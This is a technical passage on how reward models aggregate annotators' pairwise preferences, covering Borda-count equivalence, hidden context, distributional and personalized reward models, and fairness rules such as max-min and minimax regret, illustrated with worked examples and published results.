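Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores $u$ put the options in the order of their Borda counts. The proof starts from the fact that the loss has a slope of zero at its minimum. With a small penalty of weight $\lambda$ on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution, this means that for every option

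$$\lambda u(a) + \sum_{c \ne a} \sigma\big(u(a) - u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c).$$

Without the penalty, the model therefore predicts the correct total of wins for each option, though not necessarily the correct result for each pair. Adding one half to both sides, for the option's comparison with itself, makes the right side $m B(a)$ and the left side $G(u(a))$, where $G(t) = \lambda t + \sum_c \sigma(t - u(c))$. The function $G$ is increasing and is the same for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

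The Borda count can disagree with both average utility and majority votes, as in this example from the paper.

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average and beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But B beats C with 90% of the votes, and this large margin gives B the highest Borda count. B's fitted score is about 0.15 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 54% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

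The result also depends on which pairs annotators see. If they compared A with B and A with C but never B with C, A would score highest, by 0.41. The theorem describes an idealized case, because real datasets don't contain uniformly random pairs and a real reward model can't give every answer its own score. It still means that a developer who pools comparisons has chosen something close to a voting rule, intentionally or not. An and Du (2026) make the same point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

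A known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. An annotator whose favourite answer is just behind answer B can help her favourite by marking B below answers she likes less than B.

### When comparisons reveal the average

We can write a person's utility for an option as the population average plus that person's deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank options by average utility if the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every option, and a technical condition also holds. An option with a higher average is then more likely to beat any given rival, so its Borda count is higher too. The deviations don't have the same distribution when some answers divide people more than others.

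Their main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The paper gives no utilities, so suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2,$$

but 80% of the comparisons go against the answer that mentions the grant. Its score is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$ relative to the answer that leaves it out.

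Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the majority's advantage. Suppose the assistant mentioned the grant in half of its answers before this stage. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, it will mention the grant in 20% of its answers, in line with the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, it will mention the grant in about one in a million answers.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve this, because the comparisons would be the same if the 20% gained only 3 units. Including the information would then lose 0.2 units on average, so leaving it out would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with a simpler pair of populations. Option A is worth 0 to everyone in both. In the first population, option B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. B's average is therefore 1 in the first population and −1 in the second,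 yet the votes split evenly in both. Any method that uses only the comparisons ranks the options the same way for both populations, so it's wrong about at least one.

Ge and colleagues could identify the average taste from one comparison per voter because they assumed that all voters care equally overall. That assumption fails in the college example.

Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either. It requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and it lets a few people with extreme preferences outvote everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. In a Borda count, the score each person gives an option is the fraction of options she ranks below it, with ties counting half. This limits the influence of extreme preferences but also ignores how badly some students need the information.

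### Estimating a spread for each answer

To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of utilities to each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the utilities of answer $a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $s_a$, and

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right).$$

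Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced levels of utility. In both, the proportion of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain is

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a) + \mathbb{E}[s_a^2]}.$$

A low value suggests that hidden context matters a lot.

They tested the method on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include which criterion an annotator used. The table shows the explained variance.

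| Training data | Normal version | Ten-level version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Combining the two criteria lowered the explained variance in both versions, as it should. But the two versions gave quite different values for the same data, so a single value is weak evidence of how much hidden context there is.

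This was an early result with a small language model, and the researchers had to strengthen the hidden context to get it. In the original data, the questions revealed the criterion, because most of the harmlessness questions were attempts to provoke a harmful answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as they did. The test shows that the method can detect conflicting instructions, but not how well it would detect differences between people.

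They also tried the method on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The new models preferred it slightly more often when they ranked answers by mean utility. Ranking answers by the lowest 1% of their utility distribution reduced this rate to 20% for the normal version and 13% for the ten-level version.

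That cautious rule penalizes any answer that divides people, which is useful when the division is between helpful and harmful, but it would make the college assistant worse. With 80% of comparisons against the grant information, the normal version gives that information a lower mean than the alternative, although its true average is higher. The rule would then penalize the information again for a wide spread.

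### Fixing the scale

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved that comparisons don't determine the means and spreads in the normal version. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change the votes the model predicts, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number. Two answers with means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 produce the same votes as two with means of 20 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, so an estimated spread of 10 has no meaning on its own.

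This objection doesn't apply to the explained variance, because rescaling multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. But the explained variance still depends on assuming a normal distribution and on treating a person's utilities for the two answers as independent. The independence assumption is doubtful, since someone who likes one long answer probably likes others.

To fix the scale, Fang and colleagues add two yes/no labels for each answer, which they call anchors. Each label records whether the answer's utility is above a fixed threshold, $t_1$ or $t_2$. Suppose the lower threshold means "acceptable" and the higher one "good". If fractions $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people put the answer above them, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

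$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + s\,z_1.$$

On a scale where "acceptable" is 0 and "good" is 1, an answer that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 69% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2.

Each threshold gives one point on the distribution of utilities, as the midpoint between two candidates does in an election. Two thresholds are therefore enough only if the distribution is normal. In the college example, with thresholds at 0 and 5, the same 20% of students would rate the grant information above both, which is impossible under a normal distribution. The labels would still distinguish a gain of 10 from a gain of 3, as long as students mean the same thing by the thresholds.

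Fang and colleagues didn't have such labels from people, so they scored each answer with another reward model or a language model judge, and set the thresholds at quantiles of these scores. The method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets in which annotators often disagree, and it led to better assistants. But a machine's score only puts an answer on one side of a threshold and doesn't show what fraction of people would agree, so the better performance isn't evidence that the estimated spreads match people's preferences. In a simulation with known true values, the method did recover both means and spreads using the two anchors.

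The time annotators take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a psychological model that relates response time to the difference in utility between two options. If utilities are linear in the answers' features, anonymous choices and response times together identify the average preference. In the college example, students who gain 10 from the grant information should choose it faster than students who gain 3. The method assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences, so an annotator who is just rushing would appear to feel strongly.

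### The case for pooling

Developers have good reasons to pool everyone's comparisons. A reward model has to score answers to any question, but each annotator compares only a few answers, so her choices alone give only a rough estimate of her preferences. Developers also usually release one model for many people, so they have to combine preferences at some stage.

Besides, some disagreement is noise. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotators share the same scores but differ in reliability. Annotator $j$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

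$$\sigma\big(\kappa_j\,[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]\big),$$

where a higher $\kappa_j$ means that her choices follow the shared scores more closely. If this is true and every $\kappa_j$ is positive, pooled scores still rank the answers correctly in the idealized setting of the Borda theorem, because a better answer has a better chance against every rival with every annotator. But the model has no way to represent a minority with different tastes, and may classify its members as unreliable. Whether pooling is harmless therefore depends on why people disagree.

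### Why annotators disagree

Anonymous comparisons can't separate lasting differences between annotators from wavering and forced choices, though Saravanan and colleagues showed that repeated questions and a "no preference" button can. Forced choices could make up a large part of the comparisons. If an answer wins 80% of the time, up to 40% of the choices could come from people with no preference, half of whom happened to pick it. If the votes split evenly, all of the choices could come from people with no preference.

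Offering an option to abstain also requires fewer answers than repeating questions. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee for choosing the right response to disagreement requires 16 times as many repeated pairs of answers as answers with the option to abstain.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators' responses don't reflect a settled preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about. People also form preferences on the spot, influenced by the wording or whatever comes to mind.

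The researchers looked for annotators who had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs of such exchanges, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Among 44 inconsistent cases with exactly repeated content, the researchers attributed 57% to annotators having no preference and 32% to annotators forming one on the spot. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, the 57% and 32% don't show how common either problem is overall.

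PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

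The pooled verdict therefore depends on which annotators a developer includes, but this doesn't show that the consistent ones are right. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering questions about abstract preferences, and that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

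Consistent answers can also mislead when annotators interpret the question differently. One may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answer every time, so repeating the questions would show a lasting difference. If both want the same things from the assistant, personalizing it would be a mistake, and clearer instructions would remove the disagreement.

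### What labels tied to individuals add

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) compare what a developer can do with anonymous comparisons to what it can do with estimates of each person's preferences. They assume that utilities are linear in known features of the answers and that the assistant is asked the same questions in use as in training. They measure each person's welfare relative to what it would be under an assistant that picks between two answers at random.

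Under these assumptions, an assistant trained on anonymous comparisons gives each person the same average welfare as one that answers every question the way a randomly drawn annotator would. The result depends only on each question's vote shares, not on which votes came from the same person. A developer with estimates for each person can instead maximize average welfare, with or without guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The table applies these rules to the college example, treating it as a single question on which everybody votes without error.

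| Rule | Mentions the grant | Welfare of the 80% | Welfare of the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | 20% | +0.3 | −3.0 | −0.36 |
| Highest average welfare | 100% | −0.5 | +5.0 | +0.60 |
| Nobody worse off than at random | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant answers only one question, no gain is possible when everyone must be protected from a loss. It can make up for a person's loss on one question by doing better for them on another when there are many questions, but only if the developer knows which preferences tend to be held by the same people.

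Knowing who gave each answer doesn't alone reveal how strongly people feel. If a student always chooses the grant information, she could gain 3 from it or 10. Her other choices can show how much she values the information relative to advice on essays, but not whether she cares more about everything than another student does. To compare strength across students, Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Under this model, someone who gains 3 would choose the information 95% of the time and someone who gains 10 nearly always, so distinguishing them requires many answers.

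The random-annotator result and the warning about misreporting apply to different settings. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that nobody can gain by lying if annotators choose without error. In their setting, a false answer to one question makes the assistant slightly worse for the annotator on that question and doesn't help her on others. The warning about misreporting concerns an assistant that always gives the answer with the highest Borda count, so a false vote against a rival answer can change the winner.

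Developers can use a record of who gave which answer without building a separate assistant for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce, exactly or as closely as desired, the average effect of picking a person at random and following her preferences. Needing to release one model is therefore a reason to combine preferences, but not to discard that record.

They also applied the rules to a dataset of 2,387 annotators' choices between chatbot answers, describing each answer by 15 features. Both anonymous training and the rule that maximizes average welfare left some annotators worse off than random choices would have. Setting a minimum prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and most of that drop came from accommodating a small number of people. These welfare figures are calculated from the fitted preferences, so their accuracy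 depends on the linear model and the 15 features.

Estimating each annotator's preferences separately also takes more answers per person than many datasets contain. A common compromise is to pool answers only from annotators who seem to have similar preferences.

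## Finding groups among the people who train AI assistants

Before pooling choices from like-minded annotators, a developer has to identify them. Suppose annotators choose a concise answer over a detailed one 55% of the time. They might all lean slightly towards concise answers, or half of them might choose concise answers 80% of the time and the other half only 30%. Anonymous comparisons between two answers fit both populations equally well. To distinguish them, the developer has to record which choices came from the same person, offer more than two answers at a time, or collect information about the annotators. Assuming that tastes differ in only a few ways reduces the amount of such data the developer needs.

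### Linking answers from the same person

Suppose the two types exist and are equally large. An annotator who picks the concise answer once belongs to the concise-leaning type with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.3) = 0.73$. If she picks it three times in a row, and her choices are independent given her type, the probability is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.3^3} = 0.95.$$

If three choices of the concise response are anonymous, they could come from three different people, and the probability for each would stay at 0.73. If the developer assigns each person to their more probable type, 75% of the assignments are correct with one choice per person, 84% with three and 96% with ten.

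The developer also has to estimate the two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3, and each type's share, which takes at least three answers per person, as in the canteen example. With three answers each, about 27% of annotators would pick the concise answer every time, compared with 17% if everyone had the same 55% probability. A developer who only wants to know whether lasting differences exist needs less data. Saravanan and colleagues propose keeping anonymous comparisons as the main source and asking a smaller sample of annotators to answer twice. Their simulations used 512 anonymous answers per question and at most 64 repeated pairs.

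Real annotators rarely see the same question several times, so a model has to connect their choices across questions. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this with a mixture of reward models, one for each type, which they fit by EM. If $\eta_k$ is the share of type $k$ and $r_k$ its reward model, the expectation step in its standard form gives annotator $i$ the probability

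$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^+) - r_k(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^-)\big)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j \sigma\big(r_\ell(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^+) - r_\ell(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^-)\big)}$$

of belonging to type $k$. The product runs over all her comparisons, which is where the link between answers enters. As with the Irish voting blocs, the maximization step then weights her choices by $\gamma_{ik}$.

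*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses these weights to train a separate language model for each type, without reward models. The paper describes the version in MaxMin-RLHF as hard clustering, which puts each annotator entirely in one type. Hard clustering exaggerates the differences between types when people give few answers. In the example with three answers each, it would group together everyone who chose the concise answer at least twice, and estimate the two types' probabilities of choosing it at 0.83 and 0.20. Weighted assignment would leave the correct values of 0.8 and 0.3 unchanged.

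### Serving the worst-off group

Once Chakraborty and colleagues have a reward model for each type, they train one assistant for everybody. Ordinary training would maximize a single reward. Theirs maximizes the reward of whichever type the assistant serves worst, a rule they take from egalitarian theories of social choice:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

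The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The aim, according to *MPO* (2025), is to respect diverse preferences without favouring particular groups. Group sizes don't appear in the formula, so a group with 5% of users can determine the outcome as easily as one with 50%.

The rule has to compare reward levels across types, but people's choices identify only differences in reward within each type. In the college example, 80% of users lose 1 unit from reading about the Pell Grant and 20% gain 10. If leaving it out is worth 0 to both groups, mentioning it gives the worse-off group −1, so under the rule the assistant leaves it out. Subtracting 10 from both of the minority's rewards would not change their choices, but leaving the grant out would then give them −10, which is worse than the majority's −1 from mentioning it, so the assistant would mention it.

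Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Suppose a rule scores each answer using only the types' rewards for that answer, and must rank answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits the choices. Under weak conditions, the rule must then be a weighted sum of the types' rewards, apart from a constant. This excludes the max-min rule. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight types by their number of users, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

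Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret among the types. A type's regret is how much reward it loses compared with an assistant trained only for that type. Adding a constant to a type's rewards doesn't change its regret. If the college assistant mentions the grant with probability $q$, the majority's regret is $q$ and the minority's is $10(1-q)$, ignoring the penalty. The larger regret is smallest at $q = 10/11$, so the assistant mentions the grant 91% of the time. The regrets still depend on how the types' reward scales compare. If the minority gained only 1 unit, $q$ would be one half.

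### Choosing among three answers

Chidambaram and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons aren't enough to identify the distribution of tastes if each annotator answers only once. They assume that annotators choose according to a logit model and that each one's reward is $\beta^\top \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists known features of the answer and $\beta$ holds the annotator's weights for them. Their proof uses two equally large groups with opposite weights. Together, the two groups split 50–50 on every pair, as the opposed voters do in Ge and colleagues' model.

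The formula implies that unevenly divided populations have this problem too. $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$ changes sign when $z$ does, so a person with weights $\beta$ and one with $-\beta$ cancel out. Pairs can therefore show at most how many more people have weights $\beta$ than $-\beta$. A population in which 60% prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones just as strongly looks the same as one in which 20% prefer short answers that strongly and 80% choose at random.

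The table compares these two populations when the short, medium and long answers have feature values of 1, 0 and −1, and people who care about length have a weight of 2 or −2.

| Question | Choice | 60% like short, 40% like long | 20% like short, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short or medium | Short | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Short or long | Short | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| All three | Short | 52.6% | 44.0% |
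| All three | Medium | 11.7% | 29.0% |
| All three | Long | 35.6% | 27.0% |

When people choose among all three, few pick the medium answer if the population is divided. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which says that one choice among at least three options per person identifies the full distribution of $\beta$ under these conditions:

- The distribution's moments are finite and don't grow too fast, which rules out very heavy tails.
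- The options' features vary freely over a region around zero.
- The features a person sees are unrelated to her tastes.

The paper's subtitle calls three-way choices a necessity, but its proof covers people who answer only once. Two choices linked to the same person would also distinguish the populations in the table. If everyone compared the short and medium answers twice, 79% of the divided population would make the same choice both times, compared with 56% of the other. Chidambaram and colleagues note that many varied comparisons can identify one person's weights, although the number needed grows with the number of features.

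One experiment compared two-way and three-way choices using simulated annotators with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator answered once. When annotators chose between two options, the best models for the opposed personalities predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly. With three options, accuracy was 58.4% for both, but accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true personality labels and more data reached 76% and 77% for the opposed personalities, so making the groups identifiable did not remove most of the practical difficulty.

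### Correlated tastes

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without using features. In their model, each option has its own utility, and a person's utilities for all $n$ options follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A positive covariance between two options' utilities means that people who like one option more than average tend to like the other more too. Since the zero point and scale cannot be inferred from choices, the researchers fix both and assume that the utilities have no other exact linear relation.

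They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many pairs $(\mu, \Sigma)$ produce the same results in every two-way comparison. For example, if the utilities of options A, B and C have equal means and variances, every two-way comparison splits 50–50. In three-way choices, however, each option wins a third of the time if the utilities are independent, while C wins about half the time if A and B are near copies and C is unrelated to them.

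Choices from every set of three options identify both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. With three options, subtracting a person's average utility from each of her utilities places her at a point on a plane. Three lines, each marking indifference between two of the options, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The share of people who prefer one option to another gives the distance from the centre of the distribution to that pair's line, measured in standard deviations. The fraction of people in the slices between two lines then gives the angle between those lines, which reflects the correlation. With more than three options, overlapping sets of three put all the estimates on a common scale.

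The number of answers the researchers' method needs to estimate every entry to within $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and no method that chooses its questions in advance can do much better. This is a lot for AI assistants, because every response to every prompt counts as a separate option. The guarantee also contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Halving $\gamma$ would multiply the number of answers in the guarantee by about 17 million, so that number isn't a practical sample size.

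The researchers also used real people's preferences for sushi, jokes and films. From a person's ranking of four options, they predicted which of two others she would prefer. In the sushi data where everyone ranked every item, the correlated model was right 68% of the time when fitted to triples and 65% when fitted to pairs. A logit that ignored the person's other choices was right 66% of the time. For jokes and films, the correlated model fitted to triples did about as well as the logit. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. The logit's best two-item menu had two kinds of tuna, which often appeal to the same people. The correlated model paired tuna with sea urchin, and more people found their favourite on that menu.

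### What annotator information achieves

Anonymous pairs aren't enough even for a developer who wants only the average reward, not everyone's full preferences. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two answers and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from such pairs, whatever continuous function relates rewards to choices. This extends the result behind the college example to people who sometimes choose inconsistently.

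A modest amount of information allows a better approximation. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward difference between two answers for a person of type $u$, and $\bar\Delta$ its average. Standard training treats the observed share as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Shirali and colleagues add the next term of a Taylor expansion:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\, \sigma''(\bar\Delta)\, \mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

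They estimate the variance of $\Delta_u$ from pairs of answers by the same person. As with the canteen customers who chose twice, these pairs show how much the probability of choosing an answer varies between people. Dividing the variance of that probability by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ converts it to the scale of rewards.

In the opening example, the two types' reward differences are $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, which average 0.27. Standard training converts the 55% share into 0.20. The corrected equation gives the correct average, 0.27, because the types don't differ too much. The equation fails in the college example if users follow the Bradley-Terry model. The average there is 1.2, but the equation's three solutions are about −1.9, −0.6 and 2.5.

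With a label from every type on every comparison, the developer can recover the average reward difference exactly. Shirali and colleagues assume that the types are equally large and follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. Among those comparisons, the log odds equal the sum of the types' reward differences, so dividing by the number of types gives the average. In the opening example, both types choose the concise answer in $0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$ of cases and the detailed one in $0.2 \times 0.7 = 14\%$. Half the log odds, $\tfrac12 \ln(24/14)$, is 0.27, the correct average.

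However, the method discards the other 62% of comparisons. With ten types that each split 50–50, only one comparison in 512 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that discarding data is unavoidable with more than three types if the developer trains the assistant directly on the choices, using a loss that is certain to find the right answer given enough data. Training a reward model for each type and averaging them would use all the data, but it takes more computing and storage.

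The researchers also trained language models on choices by three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous data matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and those trained on unanimous choices matched it on 93.9%. But for each pair of answers, they redrew the types' choices until all three agreed. The comparison therefore leaves out the cost of discarded labels, which a developer would have to pay real annotators for.

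### When the label is a country or a party

Developers may not know annotators' types but often know their country, age or politics. Such a label helps only if people who share it also share preferences. Chidambaram and colleagues' test with four countries shows that a label can add little. They simulated 1,500 annotators, who each answered 32 questions according to how people in their country had answered in real polls. Each comparison paired the annotator's answer with a random alternative. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

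| | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of annotators | 15% | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| One model for everyone | 68.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Groups found by EM | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Groups defined by country | 70.3 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 77.9 |

Even the true country labels improved accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and in Mexico they reduced it. Britain, the smallest group, gained the most from the groups that EM found, but Indonesia and Mexico lost slightly. The regret rule did more for fairness, at least on the researchers' own measure, reducing the largest regret of any group from 3.18 with one model for everyone to 1.73.

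The simulation also makes country more informative than it would be among real people. It draws each answer separately from national figures, so two simulated Mexicans' answers differ only by chance. In the poll behind one question, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. Real opponents probably share views on other questions, and some may have more in common with people in other countries than with their compatriots. Linking each person's answers could reveal such a group, which country labels would hide.

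Party labels raise the same problem. Shirali and colleagues used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated separate rewards for Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and everyone else (7%). "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the Borda count favoured the next most sceptical answer, which was no group's first choice. Each group's rewards are estimated from the distribution of its members' answers, so a party whose members firmly disagree with each other looks the same as one whose members waver. This makes the estimated strength of preference unreliable.

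### A few shared dimensions

Instead of sorting people into types, a developer can assume that their tastes vary along a few common dimensions. A low-rank reward model gives annotator $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, \phi_k(x,y),$$

where the functions $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone and the weights $w_{uk}$ are her own. Community Notes uses the same idea with a single dimension. For 1,000 annotators and 10,000 answers, a separate score for every combination would require 10 million numbers, while three dimensions need only 33,000. Everyone's choices help estimate the $\phi_k$, so each annotator's own answers only have to determine her three weights.

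Describing each person by weights on a few shared dimensions pools people more flexibly than sorting them into types, but it can miss a minority's concerns if they don't fit the chosen dimensions. Suppose 2% of annotators care strongly about whether an answer cites sources, and all annotators differ a fifth as strongly over its tone. Tone then accounts for twice as much variation as sources, because $1 \times (1/5)^2 = 0.04$ compared with $0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$. A model with room for only one more dimension would use it for tone and treat the minority as indifferent to sources. The dimensions also have no fixed meaning, since the developer can combine them into new ones and adjust everyone's weights without changing any prediction.

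Variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates a person's position from her choices with a neural network called an encoder. The encoder reads her comparisons $D_u$ and returns a probability distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$ over a short list of numbers $z$. A second network uses $z$ to score answers. In the standard form of this approach, training maximizes

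$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\sum_{D_u} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first part rewards accurate predictions of her choices. The second pulls her estimated position towards the prior $p(z)$ shared by all annotators. This pull matters most when she has answered few questions, like the shrinkage of estimates for small groups in a poll. The encoder can estimate a new user's position from a few comparisons, so she doesn't need a new model.

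### Gains and harms in practice

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Only one of the datasets, TL;DR, contains real people's preferences. It consists of choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers used the choices made by the five annotators who had contributed most.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
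|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 simulated users | 5 people | 8 reward models |
| Comparisons with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Each annotator's agreement with the majority | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

On TL;DR, nearly all the methods performed about equally well, including a single reward model for everyone. This is unsurprising because the majority's choice matched each person's at least 81% of the time, and people's own inconsistency limits how much better any model could do. The data also came from five prolific annotators judging summaries, so it provides little evidence of how much the public disagrees over an assistant's answers.

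PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier, covers more varied people and conversations, but Dong and colleagues consider it too small to model individual annotators well. Its annotators also sometimes gave very different scores to near-identical exchanges. A method that looks for groups in PRISM would have to distinguish lasting differences between annotators from this inconsistency, using only a few answers from each person.

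The simulated users disagreed more, and personalization helped them more. Differences between methods reached 36% when users strongly disagreed. The best method learned preferences common to all users along with a short numerical description of each one. It did up to 6% better than using a separate model for each user, which came second overall but needs a lot of data from each user.

A method can have high average accuracy and still predict a minority's choices poorly. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The single reward model failed to predict this user's choices, but a separate model for this user succeeded. The method with the best average accuracy only partly succeeded, because learning from the other seven users helped less with someone who usually disagreed with them. None of the five real annotators disagreed with the majority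 this often, so the result still needs testing on people.

With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, a method trained to adapt to many other users came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on about 100,000. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the one for everybody. These users were simulated too, and they never contradicted themselves, so real people would probably need to answer more questions.

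Personalizing a reward model can also make it worse at recognizing safe and well-reasoned answers. Dong and colleagues took a model already trained to do this and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its accuracy on standard tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The large losses occurred with the simulated users, whose preferences differed most. With the five real annotators, the model's accuracy on these tests stayed about the same, but it also got no better at predicting their choices.
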